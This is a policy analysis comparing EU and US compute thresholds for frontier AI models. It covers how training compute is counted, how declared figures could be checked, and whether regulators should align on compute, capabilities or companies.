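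Integer operations matter less for now, because developers mostly train large models with floating-point numbers. Researchers have built models that replace much of this arithmetic with simpler operations, and if developers used this technique for the largest models, Californian and European totals could diverge widely. Legislators could remove the difference by changing a few words.

### A case in which later training decides

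Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model exceeds a threshold of 10^26 only if the reinforcement learning counts.

California and New York count the compute used in later training, so a model that passes 10^26 operations only after fine-tuning is a frontier model in both states. Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold but had no rule on later training. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would probably have left the model out, because the bill's separate limit for fine-tuning applied only if the original model already exceeded 10^26, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. California's law and the vetoed bill, written a year apart with the same main threshold, could therefore classify the same model differently.

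A model that uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 2 × 10^25 in later training passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 long before pre-training ends, so the later training makes no difference there. It would matter if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend so that the AI Office can concentrate on a manageable number of models. Under the Commission's current counting rules, the model's total of 1.05 × 10^26 would then exceed the threshold, as it does in California. But the study also suggests that developers need not track minor activities in detail if together they account for less than 20 per cent of the total. That exemption would cover the later training, so the developer could report a figure below 10^26.

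Such cases were unlikely when later training used little compute. The study estimates that Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 and trained to reason step by step, later training was roughly 20 per cent of the total. As developers use more compute at this stage, a counting rule will more often determine which side of a threshold a model falls on.

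### Who can check a declared figure

A common counting rule would help only if developers applied it honestly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check that a figure is correct or that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run.

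Ansari published this in April 2026, before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August. Those powers make it riskier for a company to report a false figure, but the documents still come from the company, and the Commission has no measurement of its own.

A regulator can at least test whether the documents are consistent. The AI Act requires providers to record training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption. An official could compare the estimates based on parameters and hardware with a third based on energy use. Erben and colleagues would treat a discrepancy of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. This might expose a large false declaration, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A provider that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^24 would be within that range and below the EU threshold. A company could also falsify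 all the documents consistently.

Cloud companies are a better source because they keep their own records of which chips a customer rented and for how long. Ansari considers using these records ready for practice. They usually give only an upper limit on training compute, since the customer may have used some of the time for other work. They are less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. A customer can also split its training between several providers, in which case no single provider's records cover all of it.

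Software can help tell AI training from other computing work. In one set of tests, it identified training correctly 95 per cent of the time, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

The main obstacle for the EU is that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so according to Erben and colleagues the Commission would need to enforce EU law abroad or work with other governments, such as that of the United States. The reports on computing clusters and foreign customers under Executive Order 14110 would have given the US government some of the relevant records, but it lost that basis for collecting them when Trump revoked the order. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative, in which developers ask their cloud companies for records and submit them as proof.

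A meter built into the chips would be more reliable. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record operations, but they are meant for finding faults, and Ansari considers them easy to manipulate. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, and that it would take another four years to reach enough data centres. Until then, EU and US regulators will depend on company documents, cloud records and whistleblowers.

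### What a second regulator would need

A model's compute total is of limited use to another authority without an explanation of what it includes. For example, a provider might tell the Commission that its model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, including 3 × 10^25 for generating private synthetic data. If California does not count that part, its figure is 9 × 10^25 and the model is below the state's threshold. A California official who saw only the total would wrongly conclude that the model was above the threshold.

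With a breakdown of training compute by stage, each authority could add up the parts its own law counts, so the laws would not need identical rules. To check these figures, officials would need the number of active parameters and tokens for each stage, chip details and utilisation, and the origin of any synthetic data or merged components. Cloud records would help them verify the total.

The hardware method is easier for outsiders to check, and Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation partly because it reveals less about the model. But it often cannot show how much compute went into each technique. For that, an authority needs the parameter-based method, which requires details of the model's design and training data that companies may regard as trade secrets. A developer would therefore be least willing to let the Commission pass on the breakdown that would make a European figure usable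 in California.

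## The view that shared compute terms would ease cooperation

In a footnote, Heim and Koessler make one of the few direct claims that shared compute terms would help EU and US regulators cooperate. They advise the EU to set its threshold in "operations" rather than floating-point operations, to match the 2023 US order. The broader term would still apply if developers changed the arithmetic they use for training. They think it would also keep the two sets of rules interoperable and enable regulators to work together.

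This advice concerns only the unit of measurement. Heim and Koessler do not ask the EU or the US to adopt the other's threshold, or explain how a common unit would lead officials to exchange files. They mainly argue that compute is a good first filter for any regulator, which could be true even if EU and US regulators never spoke to each other.

Pistillo and colleagues also write mostly about thresholds in general. They point out that a count of operations does not depend on the hardware or software, so figures from different companies are easy to compare, whereas qualitative measures need interpretation. They come closest to addressing cooperation when they discuss the code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed on 30 October 2023. The code addresses organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", and a compute threshold could make clear which systems those are.

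Belfield (2024) goes much further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposing an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would write common safety standards for frontier AI and check compliance. National rules would come first. He argues that governments would want to harmonise these rules because they fear that other states will undercut them and because companies dislike reporting the same thing several times.

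Belfield believes this process has begun because, he says, governments have all set their compute thresholds at around 10^26 FLOP. But the EU's threshold is 10^25. He puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but only a fifth of the US one.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) considers AI rules of every kind. It defines regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules, which should make trade easier and stop international companies from choosing the most convenient regulator. One of its four lessons from other industries is to set standards for definitions and measurement early. Google's charitable arm funded the paper, which lists lower costs for companies among the benefits.

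None of these works explains every step by which a shared compute term would lead regulators to share a file, so a supporter of the view has to combine their separate claims to make the argument.

### How common terms might lead to cooperation

The simplest benefit would be a common list of models. If the same threshold applied in Brussels and Sacramento, an official with a question about a listed model could expect the other authority to have a file on it. The list would probably be short, since Belfield thinks international rules could focus on five to ten companies. Officials already know who the largest developers are, so a common list would help more with a little-known company that only one authority had noticed.

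Both authorities would also have to learn about a model at similar times. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, it would cover more of the models that the EU covers, but it would still learn about many of them only on release, months after the Commission.

A developer might also be able to send one notification to both authorities, which would save it effort. Belfield expects companies to resist giving "slightly different information in a dozen different ways", and to resist even more if they had to repeat expensive training runs to satisfy different rules. If both authorities held the same document, they could discuss it without one having to send it to the other, although confidentiality law might still limit what they could say.

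A single notification could satisfy both laws only if they required similar information at similar times, as well as sharing a threshold. Biden's order, for example, required developers to report safety-test results, which the European notice does not have to include. A joint form would have to include everything that either law required, and each authority would need permission to accept it.

Early warning is a stronger argument for compute in particular, since developers can estimate how much they will use before they train a model. Belfield expects government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, to want to tell each other when a company plans to start a training run. The institutes could then reserve staff and computers for tests, including tests during training.

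The warning is most useful if the duty to notify depends on the planned total. Suppose a developer trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations, spread evenly over 100 days. The run passes 10^25 operations on the fourth day and 10^26 on the thirty-fourth. If each authority were notified only when the run crossed its own threshold, one would hear about it a month before the other. If both required notice of the plan, both would hear before training began, despite their different thresholds. A common threshold would still matter for smaller runs that passed only the lower of the two thresholds.

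Supporters also hope authorities could use each other's test results if they had registered the same models. In Belfield's proposal, the institutes could specialise, with one studying how models work internally and another testing whether they help people with biological tasks. He cites an agreement between the British and American institutes to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.

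Authorities cannot tell from a compute figure which version of a model an institute tested. If a developer trains a model with 2.30 × 10^26 FLOP and then fine-tunes it with another 1 per cent, the total is about 2.32 × 10^26. Both totals become 2.3 × 10^26 when rounded to two significant figures, as in the notice to the Commission, but fine-tuning can greatly change what a model does. Authorities would need a version number or a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters, along with a record of which safeguards were active during the test.

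They would also need similar test methods. Pistillo and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score, and that evaluators may choose different tests for the same ability. If a model failed a cyber test in Washington and passed one in Brussels, the cause could be the tests rather than the model. Belfield proposes that the institutes agree on the steps of an evaluation and write them into their own rules. They could adopt this shared testing standard with or without a common compute threshold.

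The last argument is that common terms would leave companies fewer gaps to exploit. Pistillo and colleagues warn that data centres could move to places with weaker rules, because developers can use them remotely. But the AI Act applies to models on the EU market wherever they were trained, so a company could not avoid it by moving a data centre. A company could avoid it by keeping a model out of Europe, but a shared threshold would not remove the incentive to do so, because the European duties would still be heavier than the Californian ones.

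A common method of counting compute would do more than a common threshold to help regulators detect false reports. Under the present rules, a company can honestly give EU and California regulators different totals for the same model. If both used one method, the totals should match, and a difference would point to an error or a false declaration. This check would work even if the thresholds differed, as long as the regulators could compare the figures.

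### The Trade and Technology Council's list of AI terms

The EU and the United States have already tried to agree on a vocabulary for AI. Their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for senior officials set up in 2021, adopted a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI in December 2022. A group of experts from both sides then collected definitions from European and American documents and from international standards, and agreed on common wording. They published a first list of 65 terms in May 2023, then revised and extended it in April 2024 after comments from outside the two governments.

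The first edition came out five months before Biden's order, when neither side had a compute threshold for frontier models. The second edition came out when both thresholds existed, but it was still a glossary and did not set a threshold, a method for counting training compute or a procedure for exchanging information about models.

The glossary also had little visible effect on the main legal definitions. Biden's order took its definition of artificial intelligence from an existing American statute. The AI Act's definition closely follows the one used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members include the United States and many EU countries.

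The council released the second edition at its last ministerial meeting under Biden, in Leuven, Belgium. The council was not based on a treaty, so its work depended on each new administration's interest.

The glossary is weak evidence against shared compute terms, because it contained no figure for officials to apply or form for them to complete. But supporters cannot cite it as a success either. The experts agreed on dozens of definitions within a few months, yet the EU and US still wrote different compute thresholds into their rules for frontier models later that year.

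### Four forms of alignment and their legal routes

The two sides could align their rules in four ways, which would require very different changes to the law.

| Form of alignment | Route in the EU | Route in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| One number | Delegated act under Article 51(3) of the AI Act | Federal statute, agency rule or executive order; amendment of each state law |
| One counting method | New Commission guidelines, or a delegated act under Article 53(5) | Voluntary federal standard; state amendments if it must be binding |
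| Crosswalk with a shared reporting form | Administrative arrangement | Administrative arrangement, with voluntary use by developers |
| Acceptance of compliance with the other side's rules | Amendment of the AI Act or an international agreement | Federal statute or amendment of each state law |

#### One number

Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the EU threshold "in light of evolving technological developments", such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, so that the threshold reflects the state of the art. The article does not mention cooperation with other countries. The Commission would therefore need a technical reason for choosing 10^26, but it could treat the match with American laws as an added benefit. Parliament and the Council would each have three months to object, and they could extend this by another three.

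Erben and colleagues want to keep the AI Office's workload manageable, which is one argument for a threshold of 10^26. Heim and Koessler caution, regarding the act's reference to efficient hardware, that cheaper computing lets more companies train a model of a given size but does not make that model more dangerous. A regulator that raises the threshold for this reason therefore saves work but accepts more risk.

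Another option is a threshold that adjusts automatically. Heim and Koessler describe one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would rise with the next record. The EU and the United States could adopt the same formula and stay aligned without further legislation. But companies often keep their compute totals secret, so a developer might not know the threshold when planning a run.

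Regulators could also adjust the threshold to account for better algorithms, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. The law might then refer to 10^25 FLOP "at 2023 efficiency". Pistillo and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to calculate this adjustment, so it is a poor basis for a common rule.

An executive order is the quickest route in the United States and the easiest to reverse. Agency rules have also proved fragile. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation to carry out the reporting duties in Biden's order, but Pistillo and colleagues describe its future as uncertain after Trump revoked the order. The bureau also used a threshold of 10^26 operations in a January 2025 rule on exports of advanced models, but announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

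A Treasury rule on American investment in Chinese technology companies, in effect since January 2025, uses 10^25 operations as one of its thresholds, the same number the EU uses. But the rule gives the AI Office no useful information about American models, because it has a different purpose and applies to different companies.

A federal statute would last longer. In April 2024 four senators, including Mitt Romney, proposed a framework in which a compute threshold would trigger notice, evaluation and licensing, but Congress did not enact it. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that Congress could let an agency update a threshold first and consult the public afterwards. Congress would have to grant this power clearly, because the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

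In December 2025, Trump ordered his advisers to prepare a proposal for a federal law that would override conflicting state laws on AI. If that law overrode the state compute thresholds without adding one of its own, the US would have no compute threshold for frontier models that the EU could match.

Until then, alignment means persuading each state separately. California's vetoed bill, S.B. 1047, would have made this easier. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it would have authorised a new state body to update the compute thresholds in line with, among other things, "widely accepted national and international standards". Under S.B. 53, the Department of Technology must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law in its annual review, but it can only recommend changes.

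#### One counting method

The EU and the US could agree on how to count operations while keeping their different thresholds. The Commission could already set a counting method under Article 53(5) of the AI Act, which allows it to specify methods of measurement and calculation so that providers' documentation is "comparable and verifiable". Revising its guidelines would be quicker, though less binding. In the United States, CAISI or its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, could publish a voluntary standard. State laws leave many details of counting open, so developers could use the standard wherever it did not contradict the statute.

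Deciding which compute to count is harder. Heim and Koessler recommend including only pre-training. They argue that scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, and that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent more compute. Companies may also fine-tune a model many times, and recounting the compute each time could mean repeated reports. Heim and Koessler suggest following guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

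When Heim and Koessler wrote this in 2024, they knew of no general-purpose model whose fine-tuning had used more than about 14 per cent as much compute as its pre-training. Training after pre-training has grown since, and both the AI Act and California's law now count it. A common method based on their proposal would therefore require changes on both sides. It would be simpler to start with the stages that both laws already include and report the rest separately.

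#### A crosswalk with a shared reporting form

A crosswalk would leave both laws as they are. Officials would create one form covering every fact that either law requires: the model's version, the planned dates of training, the compute used at each stage, the location of the chips, the tests and any incidents. They would label each entry with the law that requires it. The Commission could then ignore revenue, which matters only in the US states, and California could ignore computation that its law does not count.

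The authorities could begin with an informal arrangement and a few willing companies. Belfield describes a similar path for nuclear energy, where the first international safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. A form is weak because developers need only provide what the law requires. An American company might leave the European entries blank in the copy it sent to California, and officials there could not make it fill them in. Someone would also have to revise the crosswalk whenever one of the laws changed.

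#### Accepting compliance with another regime

California's S.B. 53 already has a clause of this kind for incident reports. It lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated federal rules, and does so, is treated as complying with California's. If it breaks the federal rules after making that declaration, it also breaks state law.

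Only federal rules qualify, so a report to the AI Office would not count. The legislature could extend the clause to the AI Act, but California might then receive less information. The federal rules do not have to require a report to the state, so a company could satisfy California's law without telling California anything. A similar clause for European reports would help California and the AI Office cooperate only if it required the company to send the report to both.

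The EU accepts compliance with the Code of Practice under the AI Act, but the act has no equivalent provision for American law. To accept compliance with a Californian or federal law, the EU would have to amend the act or conclude an international agreement. The Commission could more easily accept a document written for an American authority as evidence and still reach its own decision.

Of the four options, a shared counting method and a shared form seem the most practical. They cover the information officials would exchange, and neither requires the EU to change its threshold or Congress to pass a law. A common number would be easier to explain to the public but would give an authority less information about an individual model.

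### Whether one number would cover too many models or too few

One objection to a common number is that the two thresholds differ for good reason. The EU wanted to supervise the most capable models that already existed, while the US set its threshold for models nobody had yet built. In 2024, Heim and Koessler divided models into those below the frontier (10^24 to 10^25 operations), at the frontier (10^25 to 10^26) and above it (10^26 to 10^27).

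By July 2024, one developer with a model available in the EU, Inflection, had officially reported exceeding the EU threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, and researchers estimated that a few others had too. No one had reported a model above the US threshold of 10^26. If the EU had raised its threshold to match, the Commission would have had no known models to supervise under the compute-based presumption of systemic risk. Lowering the US threshold to 10^25 would have brought existing models into a scheme designed for future ones.

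The objection weakens as models grow. Heim and Koessler report that training compute grows fourfold a year, which is sixteenfold in two years. At that rate, the range they called the frontier in 2024 would run from 1.6 × 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 operations in 2026, above both thresholds. A shared threshold would then mainly affect models well behind the leaders. It would do less harm to either side's aims than in 2024, but it would also help authorities less in cooperating on the most capable models, since both existing thresholds would already cover them.

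The supporters' own reasoning raises a second problem. Heim and Koessler argue that stricter duties should have higher thresholds, other things being equal, because they impose greater costs. But the EU attached stricter duties to 10^25 than Biden's order attached to 10^26. If each side kept its own duties and adopted the other's number, at least one would have a threshold that did not suit its rules.

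The two sides could avoid this by using one shared threshold for notification and others for heavier duties. For example, a developer might send a short notice to both authorities at 10^25 operations, while each authority decided separately when to require safety tests or outside evaluators. Pistillo and colleagues are open to several thresholds in one law. They cite a 2024 proposal for a US statute that would require developers to register smaller models and report their benchmark results, and to have a safety plan approved before training larger ones.

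Even a short notice would become a burden if enough companies had to send one. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the amount of computation a given sum can buy doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the computing cost of 10^25 operations would fall from about $7 million in 2024 to about $3.5 million in 2026 and below $2 million by 2029. More small companies would reach the threshold, and both authorities would receive more notices about models of little interest to them.

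A common notification threshold would therefore need regular revision. Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey in which American agencies were more likely to review their rules if the law set a clear interval. For example, the Commission and the American authorities could consult each other every two years, before either changed its threshold.

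## The view that regulators should align on capabilities or companies instead

Some people who want EU and US regulators to supervise the same models think regulators should choose them by what the models can do, or by which companies build them, rather than by training compute. Training compute is useful to a regulator only as a sign of capability and risk. If it becomes a poor sign, regulators with a common threshold will agree on which models to supervise but miss some of the dangerous ones.

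In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned the use of compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that her paper lacked nuance about the purpose of thresholds, though they agreed that the proxy is crude. When Governor Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, he warned in a passage quoted by CSIS that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. Since then, developers have released small models that support this concern.

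### Training with fewer operations

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computation. *Beyond FLOPs*, a 2026 article by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, describes several. In a "mixture of experts" model, each input passes through only some of the model's parts, which saves operations. Griffin, a design from Google DeepMind, looks back at only part of the preceding text to produce each new word. It performed about as well as standard models trained on more than six times as much text.

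Training a model on a sixth of the text takes about a sixth of the compute if the model's size stays the same. The same saving would cut a 5 × 10^25 FLOP training run to about 8 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. Savings found on small models may not carry over to the largest ones, but even slow progress adds up. If the compute needed for some dangerous ability halved every year, it would fall from 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 to less than 10^25 by 2031.

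More compute also does not guarantee a better model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect Grok 4 lacked efficiency improvements that other companies had found through expensive experiments. A regulator that ranked these models by compute would have given Grok 4 the most attention.

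Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. They add that a company cannot easily exploit this to avoid regulation, because less compute gives a less capable model if the algorithms stay the same. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that a developer might accept that trade-off, stopping training just below the threshold and releasing a model that makes more errors than it would have with further training.

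### Computation during use, and small models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. On many tasks it does better when it has longer to think. Thinking longer uses more inference compute, the computation a model performs each time someone uses it, which no training compute threshold includes. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) think inference compute and the related reasoning techniques probably now contribute as much to the capabilities of frontier models as training compute.

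OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains public databases of AI models, thinks both small models probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. If so, a shared threshold set at either the European or the American level would have missed them.

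Heim and Koessler cited earlier research in which improvements made after pre-training raised capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. They doubted that such improvements would let a model overtake others trained with far more compute, partly because some of the improvements work better on large models. The results of the small OpenAI models are evidence against this view in coding and mathematics, though perhaps not in tasks that depend on broad knowledge.

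Users can also run many copies of a small model at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. They also suggest that models might keep learning while people use them. If legislators counted that computation as training, a popular model could exceed any threshold by staying in use.

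Distillation also transfers capability at a fraction of the compute. CSIS thinks that DeepSeek-R1 prompted New York's short-lived rule on distilled models, and that legislators probably dropped it because other techniques could also produce small and powerful models. A shared EU-US definition that listed techniques by name would likewise miss powerful models made with unlisted ones.

### How many models exceed the thresholds

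Nobody outside the companies can say exactly which models a shared threshold would cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) starts its forecast from a count for April 2025. Epoch AI's published list of models above 10^25 FLOP ends in mid-2025, and CSIS gave a count for May 2026. All three rely on Epoch's estimates.

| Count | Above 10^25 FLOP | Of these, above 10^26 FLOP |
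|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Epoch AI, mid-2025 | 33, and possibly 22 more | 2 |
| CSIS, May 2026 | About 18 | 3 |

The number of models ever trained above a threshold cannot fall, so CSIS must have counted differently. It refers to notable models currently on the market, which may exclude some that companies have withdrawn.

The sources also disagree about which models exceed 10^26. CSIS names Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's list, which does not include Grok 4, puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, but GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25. California's frontier models therefore come from xAI and OpenAI by CSIS's count, but from xAI and Anthropic by Epoch's. The companies know their own totals, so the law can still apply to them, but an outsider cannot tell which companies it covers.

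Epoch rates nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative ones have no figure. When a company discloses too little about a language model, Epoch usually infers the training compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, GPT-4.5's training compute could be anywhere from 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which could put it on either side of the American threshold.

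Compute estimates based on a model's performance are also a poor guide to whether compute predicts performance. Inflection reported that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40 per cent as much compute as GPT-4. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. But Epoch listed the model at 10^25 because it outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much. The lower figure would be right if Inflection had found a more efficient way to train.

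Public information about the newest closed models is worse. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, only slightly more than Grok 3 had used in February 2025. Epoch also reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the record would have reached about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Companies may have slowed the growth of their training runs or stopped disclosing them.

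The forecasts from 2025 assumed that growth would continue. Kumar and Manning projected the industry's total compute, estimated the share that would go into training released models, and divided that share between large and small models according to the 2017 to 2023 pattern. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90 per cent range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (90 per cent range 45 to 148).

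Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) predicted about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In its conservative scenario, where investment levels off and only one or two developers keep up with the largest runs, there would still be about 10 by 2027. CSIS counted three in May 2026, far fewer than predicted. Secrecy may explain some of the shortfall, because Epoch can include a model only if it can estimate the compute.

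Both forecasts imply that a fixed threshold would cover a growing number of new models each year. The moving threshold described earlier, a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, would cover a steadier number, 14 to 16 a year in Kumar and Manning's median forecast. But undisclosed training runs could lead regulators to set it too low. For example, if a company has trained a model with 6 × 10^27 FLOP without disclosing it, the threshold should be 6 × 10^26, and Grok 4 would fall below it.

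### Agreeing on what models can do

Under a capability-based definition, a model would qualify because it could, for example, break into computer systems without human help, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The EU's AI Act already allows this, because it defines its upper tier by capability and lets the Commission add benchmarks. California would need a new law to use such a definition.

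European and American testers could not simply agree on a pass mark. To reach the same conclusion about a model, they would have to share:

- the tasks and the correct answers;
- the rules for scoring, including how many attempts the model gets;
- the instructions and software tools that the model receives;
- the time and computation that it may use on each task;
- the version of the model and the state of its safeguards.

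The limit on computation during a test has become more important since the release of models like o1. If US testers let a model work on a problem for ten hours and EU testers stop it after ten minutes, they could honestly report opposite results.

The test tasks are the hardest part to share. Once testers publish them, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score is then little evidence of a model's capabilities. If the tasks stay secret, outsiders cannot check the results. Some questions about weapons could also be dangerous to publish.

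Government testers have already tested models together. In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose founding members included the EU and the United States, announced its first joint exercise, a pilot for later joint tests. American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on performance in several languages, and on whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. In 2025 members of the network tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, in areas such as fraud and cybersecurity. They focused on how to run such tests rather than on the models' scores.

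These exercises are useful experience for anyone who wants comparable results, but they did not create a common pass mark. The institutes could test Llama without exchanging company secrets because Meta had released it for anyone to download. Joint tests of an unreleased closed model would require the company's permission or a legal power to demand access.

The American cyber test of 2026 is classified, which protects its tasks but makes it unsuitable as a common public definition. European providers have to notify the Commission themselves when their models meet the criteria, which they could not do if the criteria were secret. The Commission would also struggle to explain a decision to a company, or defend it in court, without disclosing the test behind it.

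The two sides could instead publish a description of each dangerous capability and keep the test questions confidential. Each authority could then write its own test. They would still have to check that the tests were equally difficult, for instance by trying both on an openly available model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a deeper objection to using capability to decide who is regulated. Researchers still disagree about which dangerous properties matter and how to measure them. Some of these properties may appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. And if finding a dangerous capability subjects a company to heavier rules, the company has a reason not to look for one. A law could require every developer to test its models, but this would burden many developers whose models are harmless. If it required only some developers to test, it would need another criterion to choose them.

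Capability thresholds are harder to harmonise than compute thresholds. A compute threshold requires agreement on a figure and a way of counting, whereas a capability threshold requires agreement on a list of abilities, a test for each and a pass mark. Officials would have to revise all of these as models outgrew the tests. But sharing a test result would be more useful than sharing a compute figure, because it would give the other authority some evidence of what the model can do.

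### Agreeing on which companies to supervise

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating AI companies rather than models. They compare AI developers to banks. US law often regulates banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. A medicine changes much less after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. Ball co-wrote the proposal before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

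In their sample text, a company is a "covered frontier developer" if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The research must aim, expressly or foreseeably, at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person or better. The $1 billion figure is only an example, and legislators could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

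The rules would then apply to the company's activities as a whole. Regulators could ask how it protects valuable algorithms from theft, whether it vets staff who could sabotage its systems, and what it does with models it never releases. They could also consider risks that arise when models work together, such as when a capable agent draws on a weaker model's knowledge of biology.

Regulators would also have less need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A company would report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in any of its models, and would also report between those intervals if it made a decision likely to create a serious new risk. The same rules would apply whether the company called a change a new model or an update.

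Of the hypothetical models described earlier, this approach would help most with model C, which is good at cyberattacks but took only 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If its developer spent $2 billion a year on advanced AI, the company would be covered and regulators could ask about the model. A spending test could also cover model B's developer. Its revenue is too low for most of California's duties to apply, but investors often fund AI companies that spend much more than they earn.

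A company might try to avoid the trigger by splitting its research between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that such attempts would be obvious in an industry with only five to ten leading American firms.

They argue that the leading firms would still need special supervision if dangerous capabilities spread to smaller companies, but admit that they have no very good answer for the rest. This may happen soon. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. By the time two governments had discussed a dangerous capability in a leading company's model, anyone might be able to download a model with a similar one.

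A list of companies would be easier to agree on than a compute threshold, because there are few leading companies and the group changes less often than their models do. Regulators could agree informally to exchange information about certain companies without changing which companies each law covers.

A common legal definition would be harder. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on the model, so the EU would have to amend the act to base them on a company's spending. The Commission's power to change compute thresholds and add benchmarks would probably not be enough. Officials would also have to agree on which research spending to count. A company such as Google, which uses AI in many products, would have to separate its work on advanced general-purpose models from everything else.

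The change would also affect which European firms are covered. Epoch AI estimates that the French company Mistral trained two models above 10^25 FLOP. If Mistral spent less than $1 billion a year on this research, a spending trigger would remove it from the tier where the law now presumes those models belong.

American state laws are closer to the company-based approach. California, New York and Illinois already combine compute with revenue. According to CSIS, Michigan's pending bill, H.B. 4668, would instead use spending, covering developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for a model and more than $100 million on compute for all their models over the previous 12 months.

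Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest a combination, in which a company would have to follow company-wide rules once it had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. This may be the easiest version to harmonise, because the EU and the states already collect information about models above their thresholds. Regulators would still face the problems of counting compute, but only when deciding whether a company was covered. They could then look at its small models too.

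### The reply that compute is only a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of the technical objections but think critics overlook the purpose of a threshold. They argue that regulators should use compute to pick out models for notification and testing, then use the test results to decide which safeguards a company needs. They point to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level and assesses the ecological risk in detail only if it does.

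This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models. A developer that crosses the threshold must notify the regulator and test its model, but can drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. The EU's procedure for rebutting the presumption works roughly this way, though California's law has no equivalent.

It also deals with some of the problems of capability tests. A developer can estimate compute before training, so regulators can require tests from companies that might otherwise prefer not to run them. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who prefer to select companies rather than models, concede that nobody has yet found a property of models that works better as a trigger.

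But a first filter doesn't help with dangerous models that fall below it, because nobody has to test them. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could lower a threshold by about a factor of ten to allow for later improvements. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 2028, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly double the number of models covered, from 81 to 165. Even the lower threshold would probably not have covered o3-mini.

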